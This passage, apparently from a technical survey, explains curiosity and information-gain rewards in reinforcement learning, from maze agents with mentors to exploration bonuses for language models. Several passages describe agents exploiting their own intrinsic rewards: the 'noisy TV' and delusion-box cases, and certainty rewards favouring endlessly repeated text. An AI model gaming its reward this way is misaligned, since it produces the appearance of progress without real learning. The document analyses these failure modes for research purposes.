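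Mentee can also outperform its mentor, as it did in an experiment in 10 × 10 mazes with traps. Each tile had a probability of 0.2 of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than the mentor, and also more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored for themselves until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

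The comparison favored Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. With traps this common, an agent that steps on ten untested tiles has an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. The experiment shows how much a safe mentor helps in a dangerous maze, and that Mentee needs little of the mentor's time, but it does not show that Mentee's own choices are safe. Cohen and colleagues say they have no guarantee of overall safety. Mentee may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself while trying to collect reward.

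A pure knowledge-seeker probably could not use the same arrangement, because Mentee hands over only its exploration, and an agent that only explores would have to hand over everything it does.

### Guarantees that count the first mistake

Mentee's guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, covers performance only from the agent's current situation onward. If Mentee falls into a trap, the theorem compares it with a mentor in the same trap. Plaut and colleagues criticise all such guarantees, arguing that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Other researchers have obtained guarantees that count such a loss, but these require stronger assumptions.

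Cohen and Hutter also studied general environments in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible environments and defers to a mentor when it needs to explore. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an unprecedented kind of event, even one its designers did not think to list as a danger. This limits the risk when the agent acts for itself, a risk that Mentee's theorems do not cover.

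Kosoy had already shown in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) how to compare an agent with the best policy from the very start, in worlds with a finite number of fully observable states. The agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen its advisor take it there. The advisor may be far from optimal, but must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The proof again relies on there being a finite amount of information to learn. The agent learns something from its rewards about which hypothesis is true, unless all the hypotheses predict the same rewards, in which case its current policy is optimal under all of them. So the agent can fall short of the optimum only while it is learning, and with 1,024 hypotheses it has at most 10 bits to learn.

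Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removed the limit on the number of states, since a real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Their agent compares its current state with earlier ones and asks its mentor for help when none is similar enough. They compared the agent's total reward over T steps with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so all the reward lost to an early crash counts against the agent. Both the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help go to zero as T grows.

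This can take a long time. If states differ along n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps with one dimension and after 10²² steps with ten. The agent must also be able to observe the complete state of its world, and what it learns in one state must carry over to similar ones. Mentee requires neither condition.

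## Curiosity rewards in practical reinforcement learning

The knowledge-seeking agents described so far keep a weight for every hypothesis, which limits working versions to small problems such as a 10 × 10 maze. An agent that learns a video game from the images on the screen usually predicts with a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters, written θ, is one hypothesis. Computing the exact information gain would require applying Bayes' rule to every possible setting after every step, which is generally intractable.

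Practical systems calculate something cheaper and add it to the reward for the task:

total reward = r + η · i

Here r is the task's reward, which may be zero, i is the intrinsic reward, and η sets the weight given to i. Such an agent learns which actions to prefer from the rewards it has received. Unlike the exact agents, it usually doesn't calculate in advance how much an action will teach it.

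### Rewarding improvement instead of error

The simplest choice for i is the size of the agent's prediction error. As the agent's model of the world improves, the errors shrink and the agent moves on to something it predicts badly. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a world with randomness such an agent gets stuck on noise, as the Shannon agent does. Events too complex for the model to learn cause a similar problem.

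Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the improvement in the predictions. A second module, C, learns how large the model's error tends to be in each situation. After every step the agent adjusts C, and its reward is the fall in the expected error:

i = C(before) − C(after)

If the expected error in some situation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the agent receives a reward of 0.1. For a coin toss, the expected error settles at a fixed value, and from then on the agent receives no reward.

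Schmidhuber tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose responses were partly random. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search. But C is an estimate the agent has to learn, so the agent can miss real progress if C adjusts too slowly.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, used measures from information theory instead. Their agent counts how often each next state k has followed each action in each state, and uses the frequencies as its estimates p_k. They tried three rewards: the total change in the estimates, the change in their entropy, and the KL divergence between the new estimates and the old ones. The first of these is

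i = Σ_k | p_k(new) − p_k(old) |

If a coin has shown five heads in ten tosses, the reward for the next toss is 0.09. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is 0.001. The reward shrinks as the agent sees more tosses but never reaches zero.

Storck and colleagues' reward gives an agent nothing for discovering a deterministic rule. They set the reward for the first trial of any action to zero, and if the action always has the same result, later trials don't change the agent's estimate of what it does. Orseau's first agent, by contrast, could discover only deterministic rules.

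Their test worlds suited the method because all the randomness was in one state. In the larger world, which had 100 states and 100 actions, random search needed 1.6 billion steps to bring the model close to the true entropy of the world (459.0 out of 460.5 on their scale). The agent rewarded for changes in entropy needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer. In a smaller world with ten states, the curious agent did worse than random search at first. After 1,024 steps, its model's total KL divergence from the truth was 67.7, against 3.0 for random search. By 262,144 steps, its divergence had fallen to 0.35, against 1.07 for random search.

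### A distribution over the parameters

Counting works only when the agent repeatedly meets the same states. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, give the example of a simulated walking robot with 26 numbers in its state and action. Dividing each number into only ten ranges would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

VIME stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Houthooft and colleagues gave each parameter a separate normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Together these form an approximate belief q(θ), which the agent adjusts to stay as close as it can to what Bayes' rule would give. This technique is called variational inference. The reward is the KL divergence between the belief after a step and the belief before it:

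i = KL( q_new(θ) ‖ q_old(θ) )

If a parameter's mean moves by 0.5 while its standard deviation stays at 1, the change contributes 0.18 bits. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same change would contribute 18 bits, because the network's old estimate was much more precise.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks in which the agent receives no reward until it succeeds, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases.

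Giving each parameter a separate distribution ignores how parameters depend on one another. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports a test that replaced VIME's approximation with a different one but kept the same algorithm for learning actions. Exploration became more efficient on all three tasks. So what such an agent explores depends partly on how well it approximates its own uncertainty.

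VIME also rescales its reward by dividing each divergence by a typical recent value, so the reward for an ordinary step stays about the same however little the network is learning. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the differences between steps vanish once the model has learned everything. But the rescaling removes a limit that holds for the exact agent, whose total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior.

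### Prediction error with the irrelevant parts removed

Images add another difficulty, because most changes in them may not matter. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict every pixel, so if it were rewarded for errors in predicting the image, it would watch the leaves forever.

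Schmidhuber's learning progress would solve this in principle, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error and changed what the agent predicts. One network looks at two successive images and works out which action the agent took between them. To do this it learns a set of features, φ(x), that describe the parts of image x connected with the agent's actions. It has no reason to describe the leaves. Another network predicts the next features, φ̂, and its error is the reward:

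i = ½ ‖ φ̂(x_next) − φ(x_next) ‖²

In a 3D maze from the game Doom, the agent's only external reward was for finding a vest about 270 steps away. It never learned to find the vest without curiosity, but it succeeded every time with the new curiosity reward. VIME averaged 46.1%, but Pathak and colleagues took that figure from another paper that used a different learning algorithm. When they replaced 40% of every image with white noise, their agent still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

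The features remove only noise that the agent cannot influence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent control it. They found that an agent can reward itself by using the television without making progress. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. The television works much like a delusion box that shows random pictures.

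Where the agent has no such device, the same kind of reward works surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments without any reward from the task. With features like those of Pathak and colleagues, the curious agent scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. One explanation is that designers build games so that interesting events and points occur together. In *Breakout*, for example, a player who keeps the ball in play scores points and sees new patterns of bricks.

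These agents also learned to avoid dying, although they received no signal when a life ended. Dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. The information-seeking agent avoids traps for much the same reason.

### Copying a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that cannot represent the answer, and a training process that fails to find the best model. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. The paper's method gives the agent an artificial prediction problem that has no randomness and that its network can represent.

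A "target" network with random, fixed parameters turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). A "predictor" network learns to produce the same list. The reward is the remaining difference:

i = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

The difference tends to be small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The agent therefore earns reward for novelty without having to predict what its actions will do.

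The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player may have to survive hundreds of steps between rewards. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Earlier methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state had found about half. Even when trained without the game's points, agents using the new reward consistently found more than half the rooms.

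The target network always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor's task involves no randomness. But a television showing static seldom shows the same image twice. If the predictor doesn't learn to match the target on static in general, each new image can still earn the agent a reward.

### Disagreement between models

An agent can also train several models on the same experience and earn reward where their predictions differ. For k models with predictions f_1 to f_k and an average prediction f̄, the reward is the variance:

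i = (1/k) · Σ_j ‖ f_j − f̄ ‖²

Suppose the models predict the roll of a fair die. With enough data, they all predict 3.5, the average roll. That prediction is always wrong, but the reward disappears because every model makes the same one.

Of all these rewards, disagreement most resembles the exact formula for expected information gain, which averages the KL divergence between each environment's prediction and the mixture's. Disagreement uses a few models in place of the whole class and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions. But this variance leaves out how noisy the outcome is. Suppose the predictions are normally distributed with a variance of 0.01. If the noise also has a variance of 0.01, one observation yields 0.5 bits of information about which prediction is right. If the noise has a variance of 1, it yields 0.007 bits, yet the agent earns the same reward. Models that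 share a mistake also agree with each other, so the agent earns no reward for looking where it would discover the mistake.

Training several models takes a lot of computation. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, proposed a reward that takes less because it needs only one model. The model describes the next state with an internal variable z. It forms one distribution over z before it sees that state and another afterwards, and the reward is the KL divergence between them. Unlike θ, which describes the lasting rules of the world, z describes a single step. The formula allows z to record only which random event occurred, in which case noise would keep earning reward, though this did not happen in their tests.

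### How the rewards respond to noise

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared these rewards on a car-in-a-valley task with an extra number added to the state. The agent could use a remote control to replace this number with a random one. In one version the car froze while the agent used the remote, and in the other it kept moving without power. The percentages are the share of the range of positions and speeds that the agents covered, averaged over eight runs.

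| Reward | What earns reward | Main weakness | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction error | Errors about what actions affect | Noise the agent can trigger | 91.8% | 28.8% | 17.3% |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | Noise that keeps looking new | 67.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| VIME | Changes in approximate beliefs | Slow; depends on the approximation | 89.6% | 69.4% | 84.1% |
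| Disagreement | Differences between models | Shared mistakes; several models to train | 90.9% | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Latent Bayesian surprise | Changes in beliefs about one step | The variable may record noise | 91.8% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| None (random actions) | | | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12.6% |

Feature prediction error tied for the best result without noise, but fell close to the level of random exploration when noise was added. Distillation also lost more than half its coverage, though it was designed to avoid this problem. The rewards for changes in belief or for disagreement lost at most about a quarter of theirs. The exact theory predicts this pattern, but the task is small and Mazzaglia and colleagues designed it to test their own method.

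A separate test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to a 1, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement and latent Bayesian surprise eventually rewarded both steps about equally, while feature prediction error and distillation continued to reward the random step more.

### Curiosity without further training

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes exploration that is robust to noise as an open problem. It returns to learning progress, citing evidence that people monitor their own progress as they explore. The usual way to measure progress is to train the model on each new observation and check how much better it predicts, which is slow.

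Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated a way to skip the training. Large sequence models can learn "in context", meaning that their predictions improve with more examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. The researchers first trained such a model on histories of random actions in many different worlds, then froze it. In theory, a model with enough of this training predicts as the Bayesian mixture ξ does. A second network then learned which actions to take, using rewards computed from the frozen model's predictions.

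They compared three rewards. Surprise is −log₂ ξ(e), as for the Shannon agent. Learning progress is how much the log probability of e would increase, after the model has seen e, if the agent were to repeat the same action. The third, which they introduced, is how much e improves all later predictions. They calculate it by hiding e from the history and measuring how much worse the model predicts everything that follows.

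The die and the two dials from the information-seeking agent's example show how these rewards differ. Suppose the agent performs the same action twice. The table gives the expected values, in bits, for the first performance.

| Action | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain | Later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the die | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the perfect dial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
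| Read the worn dial | 1 | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.046 |

Learning progress overstates how much a reading of the worn dial reveals, because it tests the model on the same reading used to update it. Later improvement understates it, because one more reading of a worn dial confirms only part of what the first revealed. With more later readings, later improvement would rise towards 0.189.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that these relations hold whenever a result depends only on the action and the unknown facts about the world, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments. On average, later improvement never exceeds the information gain, and learning progress never falls below it. Later improvement approaches the information gain as the number of later observations grows. Learning progress approaches it only when the agent has almost nothing left to learn and both quantities are close to zero.

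The result is negative for worlds in which one state leads to the next. Suppose an action sends the agent to one of eight rooms at random, and each room has its own exit. An agent that knows all the rules learns nothing from seeing which room it is in. But if the model is not given the room, its prediction of the next step is 3 bits worse, so the agent earns 3 bits of later improvement for every jump. Learning progress has a different problem. The frozen model can predict only what comes next, so it cannot predict the same step again from the state the agent has left.

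Other formulas of this kind have the same problem. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that for any reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions, there is some world in which the reward's average differs from the information gain. The proof concerns worlds that involve chance and in which successive states depend on each other. A reward that is slightly wrong can still be useful, so the theorem doesn't rule out good exploration in a particular world.

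The experiments used only the favourable kind of world. In one experiment, the agent had to estimate an unknown function by choosing where to measure it. Measurements were noisier in some regions of a checkerboard pattern. Agents rewarded for surprise chose the noisy regions and learned less about the function than agents that measured at random. Agents rewarded for learning progress or later improvement did as well as agents trained directly on the quality of the final estimate.

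The other tests were Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret colour code, and Alchemy, in which the agent discovers how potions change stones. All three rewards worked well in the ordinary versions. Elmoznino and colleagues then added one colour or stone that produced random results. With this change, the surprise reward did worse than random choice in both games, while the other two rewards remained effective.

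Using the method outside such tests would require a predictor that stays accurate when the agent behaves unusually. The frozen models learned from random actions, but a curious agent seeks out histories that random actions rarely produce. Elmoznino and colleagues name this as a main way the method can fail. They also note that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, and that a model's input length limits how long an agent can keep learning this way.

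### Which reward suits which world

Tests on one task give little evidence about which reward is best overall. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), compared six rewards in computer-generated worlds with 100 states each. Three were novelty (visiting rare states), surprise, and information gain, measured as the KL divergence between the agent's new and old estimates of what its actions do. The other three were empowerment, which favours states that offer many predictable options; the maximum occupancy principle, which favours varied actions and unlikely results; and a reward for reaching rare or isolated states.

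The worlds consisted of corridors and rooms. Some had a "sink" room that was easy to enter by accident, some had a "source" room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions had random results. Gruaz and colleagues ran the agents for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each type. They measured how many states each agent found, how accurate its model became and how evenly it spread its visits.

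The best reward depended on the world and the measure. Novelty was best at finding states in worlds with a sink, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and kept falling in. But novelty produced worse models in worlds with a source room, where an agent has to return many times to learn all the exits. Agents seeking surprise stayed in the random room after learning enough about it, which hurt the evenness of their visits more than it hurt their models. Empowerment did poorly everywhere, because an agent can't predict the result of an action it hasn't tried and so doesn't count it as an option.

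Across 135 further types of world, information gain was best on average for finding states and building models, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An equal mix of the two was close to the best on all three measures. The agents counted every state and action exactly, so neural network errors did not affect the comparison of rewards.

Novelty can also be expressed using information theory, which makes it easy to confuse with information gain. In *An information-geometric approach to artificial curiosity*, Nedergaard describes a family of rewards that depend only on p(s), the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. One is log(1/p(s)), whose average is the entropy of the agent's visits. Another resembles the older bonuses that shrink as visits increase. An agent with such a reward would return to a rarely visited corridor even if it had nothing left to learn there.

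### Information-seeking without a bonus

In the systems above, a designer adds curiosity to the objective and chooses how much it counts. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) showed that some objectives contain an information-gain term from the start.

They describe what an agent wants as a distribution over percepts, d(e), which gives desirable percepts a high probability. The agent's prediction for an action is ξ(e). An "evidence" objective makes the agent choose actions whose percepts are likely to be desirable:

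maximise Σ_e ξ(e) · log₂ d(e)

If log d(e) is proportional to reward, this is ordinary reward maximisation. A "divergence" objective makes the agent match the whole desired distribution:

minimise KL(ξ‖d) = −Σ_e ξ(e) · log₂ d(e) − H(ξ)

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the evidence plus the entropy of the next percept. That entropy equals the expected information gain plus the average noise, the same split that distinguishes the Shannon agent from the information-seeking agent. The objective already includes the information gain, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate reward.

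Rewarding an agent for varied observations also rewards it for observing noise. Suppose an agent aims to see "left" and "right" equally often and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds it is in. It can read a dial that always shows correctly which world it is in, toss a coin marked with the two words, or look at a sign that always shows "left".

| Action | Evidence (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) | Information gain |
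|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dial | −1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Toss the coin | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Look at the sign | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The evidence objective gives the agent no preference. The divergence objective ranks the dial and the coin equally, above the sign, because KL(ξ‖d) depends only on how likely each percept is, not on why the agent is unsure. An agent with this objective can therefore be drawn to noise, like the Shannon agent. How much it explores also depends on the preferred distribution d. If d puts nearly all its probability on one percept, the two objectives become the same.

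Millidge and colleagues suggest that divergence objectives could explain why people often don't stick with the better of two options. When one option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the better one on only about 90% of trials. They then win 82% of the time, whereas always choosing it would win 90%. Millidge and colleagues argue that the extra exploration may make up for this loss when the environment changes, though their argument does not show that people follow such an objective.

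### What the approximations lose

The exact theory explains much of what happens in practice, especially which rewards an agent can get from noise. Its guarantees are harder to transfer because they assume exact updating and a model class that contains the truth, and a neural network may provide neither.

An exact agent never loses what it has learned unless something alters its memory, but a neural network can forget. VIME trains on a store of recent experience that discards the oldest samples, so it could forget something it learned early, learn it again and earn a second reward. This resembles an agent wiping its memory and repeating its tests, but it can happen without any action aimed at the memory.

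Practical agents perhaps lose the most in how they value actions they have not tried. The exact agent values these actions by what it expects to learn from them, while most practical agents receive reward only for what has already happened. When Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* without points from the game, it covered more than 30% of the first level, then reached a pit that required an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It never made the jump, so it received no reward for what lay beyond. On a later level, an agent that could not get past a hard point received almost no curiosity reward, and its existing skills slowly deteriorated.

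Such an agent may therefore stop exploring for lack of reward well before it has tried everything, so the argument that an ideal knowledge-seeker eventually tries every action does not apply to it. Stopping early is not a safeguard, because the agent has not learned which of the untried actions are dangerous.

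## Language-model agents rewarded for finding things out

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Unlike a curious agent in a maze, it starts with a lot of knowledge, because it has already trained on a vast amount of text. It can also express the same thought in many ways, so a sentence it has never written before may contain no new information.

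Researchers often train these models further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model writes out a solution and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the environment in this kind of training is deterministic. Each action is a token, and the next state is the old text with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

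The model's growing text is therefore much like the observations an agent produces for itself with a delusion box. Writing out a calculation can help a model that couldn't do it in one step, but the only new information from outside is the grade its answer receives. An exploration reward can be given for unusual text or for learning from something the model did not write.

### Rewards for unusual text

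Training on checked answers tends to make a model settle early on one way of solving problems. The older remedy of rewarding rarely visited states works badly with text. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) converted each solution into a short code and counted how often each code appeared, but most solutions received the same code or a neighbouring one.

They turned instead to the probabilities that the model gives its own tokens. For a solution of T tokens, where π(o_t) is the probability of the t-th token given everything before it, the bonus is

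B = −(1/T) · Σ_t log π(o_t)

This is the average surprise per token, or the logarithm of what the field calls perplexity. It enters the reward under a cap:

total reward = r + ω · min( |r|/κ , α · B )

Here r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training. The cap stops an unlikely but wrong solution from earning a positive reward. The bonus raises the reward for correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability and reduces the penalty for wrong ones that were also unlikely, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalty.

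The bonus does not separate new ideas from new phrasing. Suppose two correct solutions take the same steps, but one uses standard wording whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, and the other uses odd wording whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5. The average surprise per token is 0.15 bits for the standard wording and 1 bit for the odd wording, so before the cap is applied, the odd wording gets more than six times the bonus.

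Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 48.2% on four mathematics benchmarks without the bonus and 50.6% with it. When ω was held constant, the average was again 48.2%, so the gain depended on withdrawing the bonus in time. The bonus also kept the model's confidence informative about whether its solutions were correct. Without the bonus, the model at first assigned higher probability to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared during training.

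CDE includes another bonus, which measures something else. A "critic" is a network that predicts how much reward a partly written solution will earn. Dai and colleagues trained several critics on different random parts of the model's past solutions and paid the model where their predictions V_j differed:

B = standard deviation of V_1, …, V_K

The critics disagree where they have seen few similar solutions, and they disagreed more on problems from datasets outside the training set. The bonus therefore tracks uncertainty about whether the checker will accept the answer, which the model doesn't control. The average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 critics but barely changed with two.

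Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation, which rewards an agent for observations that a small network has not yet learned to recognise. Their method was first named i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. For a question q and a complete response o,

i = ‖ f̂(q, o) − f(q, o) ‖² / (typical size of this error) if the answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right

Scoring the whole response avoids a bias towards short beginnings. Five responses of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 beginnings, and most are short because only the longer responses have long ones.

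Giving the novelty reward only to wrong answers directs it to hard problems. The usual training method compares several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Gao and colleagues add the novelty reward after this comparison, so training favors unfamiliar wrong answers over familiar ones. A wrong response that scores −0.5 in the comparison and receives 0.8 for novelty ends up at +0.3, so training reinforces it.

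The benefit was largest on the hardest of three tasks, a number puzzle. In one example, the goal is to make 92 from 51, 86, 73 and 11, using each number at most once, and a solution is 11 · (86 − 73) − 51. An ordinarily trained model kept adding and subtracting and never tried multiplication. The reward raised accuracy on such puzzles from 38.7% to 47.4%, and on school mathematics from 80.8% to 82.5%. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but it has only 30 problems, so this amounts to solving 11 of them instead of 9.

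Both the perplexity bonus and the distillation reward measure variety in what the model writes. Variety can still lead to learning, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one, but what the model learns then comes from the checker's verdict.

### Why certainty is not knowledge

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the verdict as well. Their method, INTUITOR, rewards a model only for its own certainty. With U as the distribution that makes every token equally likely and p_t as the model's prediction for the t-th token,

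i = (1/T) · Σ_t KL(U‖p_t)

The reward is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it grows as the model rules out more tokens, whether or not the token it favours is correct. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others scores 0.62 bits, while a prediction of 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others scores 2.99 bits.

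Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems without showing it any answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checked answers | Certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

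In mathematics, rewarding the model for certainty worked almost as well as rewarding it for answers checked to be correct, and on code it worked better, although the model trained on certainty received no information about which of its answers were right.

A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that these probabilities are accurate over many such problems. If it picks its answer at random according to them, it is right 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of the time. If training raises the probability of the favoured answer to 0.99, the model is right about 60% of the time, but its expected surprise at the correct answer rises from 0.97 bits to 2.67 bits. Its test score has improved even though it has learned nothing about the problems and its probabilities have become less accurate.

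That can't be the whole explanation, because in the tests the models always wrote the most likely token instead of picking at random. Zhao and colleagues also found that the 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer reasoning after training, and that a smaller one stopped producing gibberish. These models evidently had abilities they did not use reliably, and rewarding certainty brought out some of them.

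A knowledge-seeking agent also becomes more certain as it learns, but only because of what it observes, whereas INTUITOR pushes a model's beliefs towards whatever it already favours. In the extreme case, the reward would be highest for text in which each token makes the next almost certain, such as one word repeated forever. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would similarly have its box print endless zeros. To limit this effect, Zhao and colleagues add a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

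*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, a follow-up from October 2026, examines whether the gains from rewarding average certainty can be sustained. It replaces the average with yes-or-no rewards, derived by comparing different levels of certainty and different responses, but still doesn't check any answers.

Mathematics scores improved both when CDE's perplexity bonus rewarded surprise and when INTUITOR rewarded its absence, so a higher score is poor evidence that a reward measures learning.

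### New observations in longer tasks

A model has more to find out when it works as an agent, taking many steps in an environment that responds to its actions. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, in which an agent might have to find a knife, clean it and put it on a counter. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026) observed that trained agents often repeat a failed action until they run out of steps, or go back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

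They penalise any step that adds nothing to the agent's memory s, the set of observations it has received in this episode:

i = −γ if log |s after| − log |s before| ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

Because |s| counts distinct observations, the rule in effect checks whether the agent has already seen exactly the same text. For each repeat, the agent loses an amount equal to a fortieth of the reward for completing the task.

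To test the penalty by itself, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents that differed only in whether they received it. In rooms that were not part of the training, these were the results after 100 training steps:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Searches that revealed something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
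| Further failed actions after the first, per episode | 10.1 | 5.1 |

After longer training, the agent completed 94.0% of household tasks, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method. It also completed 78.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 67.1%. The penalty explains the shop result less well, because the agent's repetition rate there was only slightly lower than a competing agent's (40.8% against 43.3%).

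Unlike the rewards for unusual text, this penalty depends on what the environment returns. But it is triggered by repeated replies, whether or not the agent's beliefs change. If every impossible action produces the same failure message, the agent is penalized for every failure after the first, although the second may show it that a different action is impossible too. An information-seeking agent would value that discovery. A screen of random numbers would never trigger the penalty, but it would bring no reward either, so noise is less attractive here than under a reward for novelty. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that more random environments may behave very differently.

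Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, compare what an agent expected with what it found. Before operating a phone app, the agent predicts a description of the next screen. After seeing the screen, it describes it again. P and Q are the average token probabilities in the two descriptions, and the signal is

JS(P‖Q) + λ · (average probability outside the most likely tokens)

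The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds one bit. When the signal for one app has built up enough, the system looks up that app's documentation and adds a summary to the agent's instructions. With the same underlying model, the success rate on 116 phone tasks rose from 63.0% to 69.0%.

The signal responds to the agent's ignorance of the app, but also to random content and differences in wording. A news feed that changes at every visit could therefore trigger a needless search. But the agent has no reason to keep watching the feed, because the signal triggers searches and does not reward the agent.

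### Searching a dataset for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that comes closer to rewarding changes in belief about the world. The system receives a dataset and its description, but no research question. A language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about its result, writes and runs the code, and interprets the output. The system then measures how much the result changed the model's belief in the hypothesis.

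To find the prior belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result. Because the model's answers involve some randomness, they can differ. If k of the 30 answers are "true", the system represents the belief as a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between zero and one:

prior = Beta(1 + k, 31 − k), with mean (1 + k)/32

It then shows the model the result and asks another 30 times. If m of these answers are "true", it adds them to the earlier ones:

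posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 61 − k − m), with mean (1 + k + m)/62

The surprise is KL(posterior‖prior), but it counts only if the mean crosses 0.5 between the prior and the posterior, so that the model's estimate of the hypothesis switches from probably true to probably false, or the reverse.

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the analysis, which gives a mean of 0.78. If it answers "true" only 3 times afterwards, the mean falls to 0.45 and the finding counts as a surprise. With 9 "true" answers, the mean falls only to 0.55 and the finding doesn't count, even though the model rejected the hypothesis in most of its later answers.

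In the first case, the KL divergence is 10.9 bits, which is strangely large for a question with two possible answers. Treating the shift from 0.78 to 0.45 as a change in a plain yes-or-no belief gives only 0.37 bits. The larger figure arises because the formula counts 30 answers from one model as 30 separate pieces of evidence, so asking 60 times would roughly double it without any new data. This did not distort the original search, which used a reward of 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else.

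The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis follows from the analyses above it. To decide which branch to extend, the system scores each one as

(surprises found in the branch)/N + C · √( 2 · log N_parent / N )

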